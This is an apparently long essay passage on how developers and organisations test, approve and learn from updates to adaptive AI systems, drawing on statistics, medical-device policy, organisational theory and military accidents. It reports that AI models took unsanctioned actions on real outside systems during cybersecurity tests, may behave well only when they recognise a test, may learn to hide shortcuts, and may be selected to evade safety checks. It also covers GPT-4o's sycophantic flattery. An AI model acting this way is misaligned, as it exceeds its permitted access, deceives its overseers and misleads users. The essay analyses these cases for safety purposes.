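Hospitals can instead adjust the figures statistically, by estimating what would have happened to treated patients without treatment. This harms no one, but it requires good records of who received treatment and why. If doctors acted on something they saw but never wrote down, the estimate will be wrong, and more data of the same kind won't correct it. Malarkkan, Wang and Fu (2026) similarly argue in *Vision* that ordinary records of an AI agent's work contain too little controlled variation to separate causes from coincidences. Developers can clean such records or add artificial examples, but cleaning removes only detectable distortions, and artificial examples tend to amplify the rest.

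Finally, a developer can validate the filter itself. Nirujan and colleagues argue that whatever produces labels, alerts or audit evidence must be trustworthy, including software that extracts stand-in labels from radiology reports. A team could mix known failures into the stream of clips and count how many reach the review meeting. This tests the whole path at once and takes little effort, but the planted failures will resemble those the company already knows about.

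The team would also have to repeat the test whenever it changed the filter, as the results from rearranging the language models in *AIVV* suggest. It would have to avoid changing the filter and the system at the same time, too. If the plastic-bag company released a new vision model in the same week as a stricter rule for saving recordings, the number of recordings would fall, and its engineers couldn't tell whether the cars were braking less or just saving fewer recordings.

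## Telling whether a change helped

Even if the plastic-bag company leaves its filters alone and its records are accurate, the two-thirds drop in hard stops during its four-week trial is weak evidence for the new version. The weather, the traffic or the company's other software may also have changed during that time.

The 450 cars that kept the old version can serve as a comparison. Suppose their hard stops fell by half over the same four weeks. For every 6 hard stops a car used to make, a car with the old version would now make 3 and one with the new version would make 2. The new version would then account for a reduction of one third (from 3 to 2) instead of two thirds (from 6 to 2), provided both groups drive in similar places.

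Expanding into new places can also look like progress. Suppose a fleet makes 10 hard stops per thousand miles in a windy city and 4 in a calm one. At first it drives only in the windy city, but in the month of a release it moves half its miles to the calm one. Its overall rate falls from 10 to 7, although the cars are no better. Even if the release made hard stops 10% more frequent in both cities, the overall rate would still fall to 7.7.

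Companies also tend to make changes when things are going badly, and many bad spells end by themselves. Suppose 20 districts each average 10 hard stops a week, with chance variation. In a typical week, the worst district will have about 16. If engineers give that district's cars a revision that does nothing, they should still expect about 10 hard stops there the next week, a fall of nearly 40%. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The effect is strongest when counts are small, so it can easily mislead a company that revises its software after a cluster of crashes.

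### A/B tests and switchback tests

In an A/B test, a developer assigns users, patients or vehicles at random to the old version or the new one and runs both over the same period. Weather, season and other releases should then affect both groups about equally, and the developer can calculate how large a difference chance alone would produce. If the plastic-bag company had chosen its 50 cars at random, it could attribute any difference larger than that to the new version.

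The test measures an average effect on one outcome, in the places and weeks it covered. It doesn't show whether the new version harmed a minority of users, or how it would behave in conditions the test didn't cover, such as snow. Detecting rare harms takes enormous mileage, as it does in any comparison of two versions.

The calculation also assumes that analysts don't check the results repeatedly and end the test when they like what they see. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) simulated two-week tests of new features in a shopping app, with an AI agent analysing the results and deciding whether to launch each feature. When the agent proposed checking the data every day, the chance of launching a useless feature rose to 17%, against an intended limit of 5%.

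An A/B test can give the wrong answer if one group's version affects the other group. Suppose a ride-hailing company has 100 free drivers and 200 people who want a ride, and lets a new assignment system handle half the requests. The new system claims drivers faster, so it fills 60 of its 100 requests while the old system fills 40. This makes the new system look 50% better, but either system would fill only 100 requests if it handled all 200, because there are only 100 drivers.

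A switchback test avoids this by running one version at a time across a whole city and switching between versions, perhaps every hour. Lyft tested its self-updating assignment system this way. The developer should randomize the order, because strict alternation every 12 hours could run one version only during the day and the other only at night.

Effects can also carry over from one period to the next. If the old system has just sent 30 drivers to the airport, they are still there when the new system takes over. The developer can ignore data from the start of each period or make the periods longer, but longer periods leave fewer to compare. Two weeks contain 336 hourly periods but only 14 daily ones. A switchback test also can't measure harms that take weeks to appear, since both versions will have run many times by then.

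Cars and medical software have a similar problem when people adapt to the system. If pedestrians learn that driverless cars always stop, they may step out in front of cars running either version. A radiologist who learns something from the new version's marks may read other patients' scans differently. The developer can assign whole cities or hospitals to each version instead, but with only four cities, a local event in one could distort the result.

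Safety may rule out a controlled test. A company that has found a dangerous fault in its cars can't reasonably leave half of them unfixed to measure how well the fix works. If installing the update takes a week anyway, the company can update the cars in random order and, for a few days, fairly compare those that have the fix with those that don't. After that, it can only compare the fleet's performance with its performance before the update.

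### Fixing one case and breaking another

A new version that does better in a well-run test may not be better everywhere. In ordinary software, an engineer can often add a rule for plastic bags without affecting how the program handles dogs. A neural network uses the same weights to recognise many objects, so changing them to improve how it recognises bags can also affect how it recognises dogs.

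Suppose a network gives each object a danger score, and the car brakes if the score is above 50. A plastic bag scores 55, a small white dog 58 and a brown dog 75. Retraining takes 10 points off anything small, pale and moving, so the bag now scores 45 and the white dog 48. The car still brakes for the brown dog and correctly ignores the bag, but it also ignores the white dog.

D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described this problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) with the phrase "changing anything changes everything". A model learns how much weight to give each input in the presence of the others, so changing one input can alter how it uses all the rest. They also warned about models built to correct another model's mistakes. Improving the original model can then make the whole system worse, because the second model still corrects mistakes that no longer occur.

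An average can hide the cases that a change broke. If the old version handles 900 of 1,000 test cases correctly and the new one handles 920, the new version may have fixed 20 cases and broken none, or fixed 90 and broken 70. Only comparing the two versions case by case can show which happened.

Researchers have recently made such comparisons for language models, which developers replace often. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive models grade passages from 0 to 3 for relevance to a search query, and compared the grades with human ones. They used two sets of instructions and kept each the same across models. The table shows the results per 100 passages for the simpler set.

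| Update | Broken | Fixed | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 6.7 | 21.9 | +15.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite | 5.7 | 10.7 | +5.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash | 2.3 | 2.8 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 22.6 | 9.8 | −12.8 |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 28.0 | 7.1 | −20.9 |

(The numbers of fixed cases are approximate and follow from the broken cases and the accuracy of each model. The paper's text describes the broken cases as a share of the old model's correct grades, but they fit its accuracy figures only as a share of all grades.)

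Llama 3.1 was a clear improvement over Llama 3, but it made mistakes on more than a quarter of the cases Llama 3 had graded correctly. Some of these new errors are minor, since a grade of 2 counts as wrong if the human gave a 3. The effect of an update also depended on the instructions. When the models instead had to work through a list of questions about each passage, GPT-5 Mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-4o Mini. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that improved someone else's product will improve theirs.

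Regressions also occur when every update raises average accuracy. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examines six updates of small open models released between 2023 and 2025. Each update raised average accuracy, by 4 to 29 percentage points. But on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, each new model failed 10 to 17 problems that its predecessor had solved. The predecessors had solved between 43 and 125. One new model answered that the loudest animal on Earth is the howler monkey, while its predecessor had correctly said the blue whale.

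Sheng and Lu looked for signals that would identify the broken cases in advance, such as low confidence in an answer or a large difference between the two versions' outputs. No signal worked reliably across tasks and updates. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This gave a clear overall gain in only one of the three examples they showed, because the old model got some of those requests wrong when the new one would have got them right. Developers therefore still have to rerun old cases to find regressions, and they can rerun only the cases they kept.

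### The arithmetic of repeated approval

A developer who tests each change properly will still approve some useless ones if there are enough changes. In a test at the 5% level, a useless change has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the developer tests 20 useless changes, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With one useless change a week for a year, that chance is 93%.

How much this matters depends on how many of the proposed changes help. Suppose that 10 out of 100 do and that the test detects 80% of those. On average, the developer approves 8 useful changes and between 4 and 5 of the 90 useless ones, so more than a third of the approved changes do nothing.

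The measured gains of approved changes also tend to be too large, because a change is more likely to pass when chance inflates its measured gain. A developer who adds up those gains will overestimate how much the system has improved.

Many changes are made for reasons other than improving accuracy. A developer may want to switch to a cheaper camera and need to show only that the system hasn't become much worse. The usual test then allows accuracy to fall by a margin, such as one percentage point. If ten changes in a row each lower accuracy by the full margin, a system that started at 95% accuracy ends at 85% after passing every test.

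### Bio-creep in medical software

Drug researchers call this decline bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug has to be only about as good as the last one approved. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examined whether it could also happen to medical software, which is much easier to change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had just proposed letting manufacturers make some changes under a plan agreed in advance.

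One study simulated software that classifies patients as sick or healthy. A new version was acceptable if its sensitivity and specificity each fell by no more than five points and at least one of them improved. The study compared six policies for approving updates, including never updating and approving everything. Another policy tested each new version against the original, and another tested it against the last approved version.

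The remaining policies, BAC and BABR, test each new version against every version approved so far. Under BAC, each test uses part of a fixed allowance for error, which keeps the expected number of bad approvals below 0.2 in any window of 15 periods. The policy can use that part again once the test falls outside the window. BABR works similarly but grants extra allowance when a version proves better than an earlier benchmark.

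The table shows the software's sensitivity in three of the simulations. In "gradual decline", each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated between versions. In "ups and downs", the proposals improved for 15 periods and then alternately got worse and better. In "more data", the developer kept retraining the same model as data accumulated.

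| Policy | Gradual decline, at end | Ups and downs, at end | More data, at end | More data, average over run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | not reported | 71.1% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| Compare with original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 95.8% | 84.5% |
| Compare with last approved | 71.5% | 80.1% | 95.6% | 84.0% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 95.2% | 82.5% |
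| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 95.4% | 82.5% |

In the first simulation, comparing each version with the last one approved let through about nine updates, and sensitivity and specificity each fell by roughly seven points. Comparing each version with the original prevented that decline but failed in the second simulation, where the original was so poor that the software could lose much of its improvement and still pass.

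BAC and BABR avoided both problems, and Feng and colleagues conclude that this did not cause a substantial loss of good updates. That is a fair conclusion about the software's final performance. But when every update was likely to help, patients waited longer for the better versions. Sensitivity averaged 82.5% over the run, almost ten points lower than if the developer had approved every update.

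These results assume that patients and diseases stay much the same. In another simulation, the versions' relative performance shifted over time, so a bad version could look good for a while. BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% without any updates. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) also warns that such methods control errors only if the data follow the same distribution throughout. This is a serious limitation for adaptive systems, which developers often update because conditions have changed.

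Feng and colleagues acknowledge that BAC and BABR can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years and that an automatic policy handle the changes in between.

Medical software on the market today changes less often than the software in these simulations. *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing medical AI after release, explains that manufacturers generally lock such software once regulators authorise it. But if a product's performance did decline gradually, the FDA's adverse event database would not show it, because manufacturers don't have to report such declines.

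### How reuse wears out a test

Policies like BAC work only if the tests stay informative, and a fixed set of test cases becomes less informative each time a developer uses it to choose between versions. Suppose a developer tries 100 variants of a model on the same 1,000 cases, and all of them are really 90% accurate. If their mistakes are unrelated, chance will spread the scores by about one point either way, and the best variant will score about 92.4%. The developer keeps it and reports a gain of more than two points, but on new cases it will score 90% again. (Variants of one model usually share many mistakes, so the spread would be smaller in practice.)

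Although none of the variants trained on the test cases, the developer fitted the result to those cases just by choosing among the variants. The fit can become much closer if the developer also studies which cases failed and revises the model to fix them. Sun and colleagues describe the extreme case, a version that would always pass the test because it answers every stored case correctly, even though it answers everything else wrongly.

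Tests of whether an AI system is safe have the same problem. *Putting up Bumpers*, a personal essay by an Anthropic employee, proposes stepwise revision for advanced AI. Developers would train a model, then use perhaps half a dozen largely independent methods to look for signs of misalignment, meaning that the model pursues aims they did not intend. The essay compares these methods to the bumpers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. If developers found a warning sign, they would look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again.

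The essay acknowledges that each round applies "a bit of selection pressure against our bumpers". If a model passes after many rounds, developers may have selected one that is good at evading the tests. The essay considers it plausible that developers with excellent and varied tests could repeat the process thousands of times without much damage, but with only two or three tests and some bad luck, a handful of rounds could be too many. It recommends adding new kinds of test late in the process.

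A long run of failures makes an eventual pass less trustworthy, even if repeated use doesn't make the tests less reliable. Suppose a company's tests pass every safe model and 1 in 100 dangerous ones. If half of its training attempts produce a safe model, a model that passes has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If only 1 attempt in 100 produces a safe model, the company will reject about 50 models before one passes, and that one has about a 50% chance of being dangerous.

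The true risk could be higher, because each attempt is designed to remove the most recent warning sign and may do so without fixing the fault behind it. Similarly, Google's accidental penalty trained a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts.

Some recent experiments show how easily repeated revision can produce gains that don't last. Parashar, Douglass and colleagues (2026) built Vestrum, a system that automatically revises the software around a language model, such as its instructions, memory and checks. Vestrum learns from a handful of long tasks, so the easiest way to raise its score would be to copy the answers to those tasks into the software. To prevent this, a filter rejects revisions that contain facts from the tasks.

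On seven programming tasks used for development, the full system passed 16 checks that the original software had failed every time, and failed one that the original had always passed. On eight new tasks, the share of checks passed rose from 63.7% to 70.3%.

Parashar and colleagues then tested versions of the system with parts removed. One version, without the filter or the rule that limits a revision to one kind of task, gained only two checks. Its first revision broke two checks on a different kind of task, and three checks it gained in one run did not reproduce in the next. Because this version lacked several parts, the comparison can't show how much the filter alone contributed. Another version revised the software's code and its prompts in the same round, and the record of the run could not show which change had made the difference.

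They also found that extra checking could do harm. On a memory test, they added a step that re-examined every finished answer. It rewrote 82 of 120 answers, correcting 5 that had been wrong but introducing errors into 9 that had been right.

However, repeated revision doesn't always overfit. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), AI agents repeatedly rewrote themselves, and their gains carried over to benchmarks that weren't used to select the changes. Some of the largest gains were in weather forecasting, which the selection tasks didn't include. Vestrum's improvement on new programming tasks is further evidence that gains can carry over. In both cases, the researchers could tell the gains were real because they had kept some tasks out of the revision process.

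### Fresh tests for every update

Developers can also create a new test for each update, so that no test becomes unreliable through reuse. In October 2026, Sun and colleagues proposed a way to do this, called continual validation, for AI agents that analyse data and reach yes-or-no decisions. It controls the rate of false positives, where the agent decides yes but the correct answer is no. A single change can affect this rate greatly. Sun and colleagues cite an agent whose estimated rate on one benchmark rose from 8.2% to 78% when its language model changed from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Haiku 3.5.

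The method has five steps:

1. Freeze the proposed version, including its model, prompts, tools and code.
2. List scenarios in which the true answer is no, and add new ones if the version uses information that the existing scenarios don't vary.
3. Simulate new data for every scenario.
4. Run the version on these data alongside a standard reference analysis, and calculate an upper bound on its false-positive rate in each scenario.
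5. Deploy the version if every bound is at or below a set level, and otherwise keep the current one. Either way, tell the developer the result.

The developer can use that result to design the next version, but can't fit that version to its test data, because those data don't exist until after the freeze.

Fresh data alone would not stop errors from accumulating over many updates, so the method also gives each update a smaller allowance for error than the last. In the experiments, the allowance for all updates together was 0.4%. Update number r received

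0.4% × 6 / (π²r²)

which is about 0.24% for the first update, 0.06% for the second and 0.0024% for the tenth. The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, so the total can't exceed 0.4% however many updates the developer proposes. Another 0.1% covers possible errors in the reference analysis. The chance of ever approving an invalid version is therefore at most 0.5%, and this holds however the developer chooses the updates.

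Sun and colleagues set the approval level at 4.52% to keep the chance of a false positive in each decision to at most 5%. Even if an invalid version went undetected and always gave a positive result, the overall chance of a false positive would be at most 99.5% × 4.52% + 0.5%, or 5%.

The smaller allowances require more simulation, but the amount grows slowly. Under their formula, a version with a true false-positive rate of about 3.5% needs about 24,000 simulated data sets per scenario if it is the first update and 58,000 if it is the hundredth.

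They tested the method on two agents. One decided whether a drug product delivers its active substance to the body the same way as a reference product, and the other decided whether to launch new features in the shopping app. Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the developer and proposed ten updates in each of 20 runs. The table shows how often each way of approving updates let through a version with a false-positive rate above 5%.

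| Approval method | Runs with an invalid version, drug agent | Runs with an invalid version, shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | 60% |
| Approve if it detects more real effects | 100% | 95% |
| Reuse the same benchmark | 20% | 0% |
| Choose from options fixed in advance | 0% | 0% |
| Continual validation | 0% | 0% |

Checking only for improvement was no safer than not checking at all, because a version that reports effects more often finds more real effects but also more false ones. In the shopping runs, one version that passed this check had a false-positive rate of 82%.

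Choosing from fixed options was safe but kept the agents from using new ideas. Sun and colleagues compared each method with an ideal developer who knew every version's estimated error rate and ability to detect real effects. The fixed options achieved 52% of that developer's ability to detect real effects in the drug runs and 80% in the shopping runs. Continual validation achieved 82% and 96%. The reused benchmark did slightly better in the shopping runs, at 98%, because its stored cases happened to cover the faults that arose there, but they did not cover the faults in the drug runs.

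The mathematical guarantee covers only the scenarios the developer simulates. Sun and colleagues also tested the approved drug agents on 690 scenarios not used for approval. The false-positive rate stayed at or below 5% in at least 666 of them. It rose as high as 5.8% in the others, where patients' responses affected whether they dropped out of the study. In another experiment, choosing some scenarios at random helped catch 12 updates that raised the error rate at study sizes outside the original list.

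*A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same phrase for a different method. A digital twin is a computer model that follows the state of a physical machine. When incoming data suggest that the machine has changed, the method updates the model and tests whether its predictions have improved before deploying it. In a simulated metal-printing process, this improved predictions and reduced violations of operating limits. The method uses data from the process, so it doesn't need a list of scenarios, but it can test an update only on conditions that have already occurred.

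A driverless-car company could follow Sun and colleagues' five steps with simulated traffic, but the simulation would be much harder to trust. A programmer can simulate a useless shopping feature just by setting its effect to zero, so the true answer is certain. With simulated crashes, the true answer is uncertain because simulated children and cameras may not behave like real ones. The method also assumes that a version can't distinguish simulated cases from real ones, which is easier to achieve with a table of purchases than with a camera image of a street.

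## How people in an organisation come to disagree about results

Even when a well-run test shows the plastic-bag company that its new version reduced hard stops, people who read the result can disagree about whether an event happened as reported, what caused it, whether it is typical, and whether it is acceptable. Each question needs different evidence, and meetings go badly when people answer different questions without noticing.

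Suppose that in the third week of the trial, a passenger reports that her car hit a small dog. She pressed the help button, which saved a recording. It shows something pale crossing the road for about half a second while the car drives on. The bumper has a fresh scuff, but nobody finds a dog.

The engineers replay the recording through the old version, which doesn't brake either, so they conclude that the update isn't to blame. The operators who watch the fleet from a control room remember three similar moments that month. Nobody logged them, because the cars touched nothing, but the operators now suspect a pattern. The company's lawyer objects to an email headed "car hit dog", because nobody has established that it did and she may have to explain the phrase in court. She asks for "reported contact with an unidentified object" instead. The manager points out that needless hard stops, which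 have twice led drivers to run into the company's cars, are down by two thirds, and that withdrawing the new version would bring them back.

The engineers are talking about the cause of the incident, the operators about how common such cases are, the lawyer about what happened, and the manager about what the company should accept. Their positions are all reasonable and don't contradict each other, but an argument about whether to "take the incident seriously" could go on for a long time because it doesn't separate these questions.

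Their answers also affect each other. The replay shows that the update didn't cause the fault, but it also suggests that all 500 cars have the fault and may have had it for years. The lawyer's wording is accurate, but an engineer who later searches the records for dogs won't find this case.

More evidence would help resolve some of these disagreements. Hair on the bumper might show what the car hit, and recordings saved at random would show how often cars ignore such objects. People would still have to judge how many collisions with dogs are as bad as one rear-end collision, which no recording can settle.

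People can even disagree about the facts without anyone reasoning badly. Suppose the recording is three times as likely if the object was a dog as if it was a bag. An engineer who thinks 1 in 50 such objects is a dog should put the chance that this one was a dog at about 6%. An operator who knows the street runs past a dog park, and whose initial estimate was therefore 1 in 5, should put it at 43%.

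### Incidents that people read in different ways

Anthropic faced most of these questions in 2026, after its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company disclosed three incidents on July 30, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, it discovered a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

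The company also gave different accounts of the cause. It told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, according to a critic's list that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. In its September assessment, the company judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

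Both causes were probably necessary. Without the misconfiguration the models couldn't have reached anyone's systems, and more cautious models might have stopped when they saw signs that the systems were real. When people have to choose one of several necessary causes, they often choose the one they think should change. A network engineer would fix the connection, and a researcher who trains models would look at the training.

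A separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute raised the question of how typical its result was. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The model also had internet access and lacked the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so the rate can't be applied to ordinary use.

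According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. Both explanations fit the same test scores, but if the models behaved well because they recognised a test, the scores are weak evidence of how they would behave elsewhere.

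### What organisations learn from unclear experience

James March and Johan Olsen described this problem in "The Uncertainty of the Past" (1975), an article about how organisations learn when events are ambiguous. Ideally, people's beliefs shape their actions, their actions shape what the organisation does, the world responds, and people correct their beliefs. March and Olsen pointed out that this cycle can break at any point. An operator may learn that a screen is confusing but have to follow the procedure anyway. An engineer may change her mind and argue for a fix without changing what her organisation does. The organisation may take credit for an improvement that would have happened without it.

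People form beliefs about what happened and why even when nobody can tell. March and Olsen suggested that they then tend to attribute good events to colleagues they trust and bad ones to colleagues they distrust. If the plastic-bag company's operators distrust its engineers, another ambiguous recording may deepen that distrust even though neither group learns anything about dogs from it.

Barbara Levitt and March used the term superstitious learning in "Organizational Learning" (1988) for cases where people feel strongly that they have learned something but have wrongly connected actions with outcomes. They thought it especially likely when results depend little on what people do, as in very good times, when almost any routine seems to succeed, or very bad times, when none does.

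Suppose 95% of software releases are harmless, whoever approves them. A manager who approves 20 releases will be right about 19 times and will reasonably feel that she has good judgement, although someone who approved them all without reading anything would have the same record.

Near misses are ambiguous in another way. March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz observed in "Learning from Samples of One or Fewer" (1991) that when a pilot avoids a collision, this is evidence both that the danger is real and that the system can cope with it. An engineer who sees a car stop 20 centimetres from a child may want to withdraw the software, while a colleague may take the same stop as proof that the brakes work. To choose between these readings, they would need to know how often the car stops in time in similar situations.

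Even when people agree that something went wrong, they may disagree about how much to reconsider. Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished single-loop learning, in which people correct an action, from double-loop learning, in which they revise the assumptions behind it. A thermostat that turns on the heating when a room falls below 20 degrees is an example of single-loop learning, while asking whether the room should be at 20 degrees is double-loop learning.

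Stepwise revision makes single-loop learning easy. The company can retrain its model on white dogs this month and pale cats the next, and every release will fix something. But it may never ask whether fewer hard stops is the right goal, or why its cars record data only when they brake. Those questions are harder to raise because someone at the meeting probably chose the goal and the recording rule.

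Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, propose testing whether an assumption needs to change by asking whether people can explain a failure using the variables that the organisation already considers. Suppose a customer-service rule says to show empathy to upset customers before discussing solutions, and following it enrages a customer who only wants to know the size of a refund. Adding "show less empathy" would correct the action, but it would be better to add a variable that the rule lacked, the kind of help the customer needs. In the dog example, the company might find that it has to consider how long an object is visible as well as its size and colour.

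### Blame, secrecy and the high-reliability reply

These accounts assume that people want to learn. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan argued that organisations also have reasons not to learn. He studied the safety record of US nuclear forces during the Cold War, looking for accidents and false alarms that official histories had played down.

One false alarm happened on October 28, 1962, at the end of the Cuban missile crisis. Radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. Somebody had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite appeared over the horizon. In 1979, training data again got into the live warning system and produced a false alarm of a large Soviet attack.

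Sagan gave several reasons why organisations fail to learn from such events. Their causes are often unclear. Leaders have an interest in blaming junior staff, because blaming the design would implicate the people who approved it. Junior staff expect to be blamed, so they leave incidents out of their reports or describe them favourably. Secrecy also prevents units from sharing what they have learned.

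Sagan was testing two schools of thought. Charles Perrow had argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure quickly leads to the next. Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, had studied what they called high-reliability organisations, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which run hazardous technology with very few accidents. Sagan concluded that the nuclear evidence fitted Perrow's view better.

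The Berkeley researchers' best evidence is their description of daily work. On the carriers they observed, even the most junior sailor on the flight deck had the authority and the duty to stop flight operations if they saw a danger. The navy did not punish sailors who stopped operations needlessly, and often praised those who turned out to be right. Whoever knew most about a problem made the decisions, whatever their rank, and crews practised constantly. These practices weaken the incentives Sagan described for hiding mistakes. La Porte and Rochlin replied to critics that they had never claimed such organisations could rule out accidents.

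The record of US naval aviation partly supports them. The service lost 776 aircraft in 1954, and its rate of major accidents per flight hour has since fallen by more than 90%. But the navy also introduced angled flight decks, better aircraft and standard procedures over those decades, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to its culture.

The high-reliability researchers also chose organisations that already had good records, so it is hard to know whether others with the same habits had worse records. An aircraft carrier's crew gets clear feedback within seconds of every landing, many times a day. A company that waits months to learn whether its software has injured more people could copy the crew's habits and still not get that kind of feedback.

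### Faults that people already knew about

Jeffrey Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that both schools start too late, because they examine how an organisation runs a system after receiving it, when designers have already made most of the decisions that affect safety. He blames the "waterfall" method of development, in which a contractor moves from requirements to design to testing and hears from users only near the end, when changes are expensive.

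His starkest example is a Patriot air defence battery's failure to intercept the missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in February 1991. A 1992 report by the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, described the timing fault responsible. The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second but stored one tenth as a binary number that was about 0.000000095 seconds too small. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths, its clock was wrong by about a third of a second, so the radar looked for the missile 687 metres from the right place.

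Nobody disputed the fault or its cause. Israeli data had revealed it two weeks before the attack, and engineers had written a patch. But the fault seemed unimportant to army officials because they wrongly assumed that crews did not run their batteries for that long without restarting them. They sent a warning about "very long run times" without giving a number of hours, and the corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

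Three of the Patriot system's 12 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq were friendly-fire incidents. In the first, a Patriot shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Two days later, another locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery without causing any casualties. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

The Patriot system had trouble telling friend from foe, as it had in training exercises. Pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. In 2005, a Defense Science Board task force wrote that it "remains puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support for a robust fix.

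Ding attributes this to the way the army bought the software. Raytheon, the main contractor, had worked on upgrades since 1985, and users tested their part in the system only near the end of each development cycle. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot units for decades, says the developers believed in an acquisition process in which "when it's finished, it's finished". The Army Research Laboratory first investigated whether Patriot crews had been alert enough. After reviewing 20 years of the system's development, it warned against blaming them too much.

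Part of the Patriot case does not fit this explanation. When Patriot radars close to each other followed the same aircraft, they could produce false tracks that looked like ballistic missiles. These false tracks contributed to the loss of the F/A-18, and Ding accepts that developers would have struggled to foresee the problem.

The other two accidents show how the cause identified can depend on the investigation's scope. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending as if to attack. Congress and the navy concluded that the crew had seen what they expected to see. Others have suggested that the crew mistook falling range figures for altitude, or that Aegis had reassigned the airliner's track number to another aircraft without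 alerting them.

Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the 1970s and had served on ships with similar systems, fought unsuccessfully for a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without it, operators had to compare altitude readings and calculate the change themselves during a battle. Yet the 153-page official report mentions the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA, which built the system. Ding observes that serving officers usually run such inquiries and prefer not to implicate senior procurement officials, which is the politics of blame that Sagan described.

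In 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker, and ten sailors died. The navy first blamed the crew and dismissed the ship's top officers, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the touch-screen controls had made the crew's errors more likely. Sailors regularly turned the touch screen off to avoid moving the rudder by accident. In a navy survey after the collision, crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

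The McCain case also complicates the high-reliability school's advice to let experienced people bypass procedures. The ship's commander had got used to running the navigation system in backup mode, partly because he could not understand some of its automatic functions. That mode removed safeguards and let different stations take over the steering, which contributed to the crew's confusion.

Ding contrasts these accidents with a success. In August 2021, the US and its allies flew more than 120,000 people out of Kabul in 17 days. The air force scheduled the flights with a tool from Kessel Run, its own software unit, which develops in short cycles with constant feedback from users. When the number of flights overloaded the tool, the team fixed it within 12 hours. The engineers tested each change on a separate copy of the tool first, while liaison officers asked the planners what they needed.

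Ding is cautious about this comparison because Kessel Run succeeded at one mission, where an error would probably have left an aircraft without a tanker to refuel it, forcing it to land somewhere unsuitable. He doubts that continuous delivery suits systems such as nuclear command and control.

Four cases can show how a process leads to accidents, but not how often. He chose the three accidents because scholars treat them as typical examples for the rival theories, which makes them a fairly hard test for his own. But the comparison includes no waterfall system with a good record and no iteratively developed system that killed someone. The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe could be an example of the second kind, since Uber was developing its software through repeated road tests.

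Hindsight also makes these cases hard to judge. If a weapon has 300 open fault reports and one of those faults later kills someone, investigators will ask why nobody acted on that report, but they seldom look at the other 299. The Vincennes case is stronger evidence because the General Accounting Office did its interviews about weaknesses in the testing of Aegis before the ship shot down the airliner.

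The cases show that feedback alone isn't enough. Patriot crews and pilots had reported the identification problem for years. In Kabul, by contrast, the people who heard the complaints could change the software the same day, without needing anyone else to agree that the complaints mattered.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had both quick feedback and the power to act on it when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

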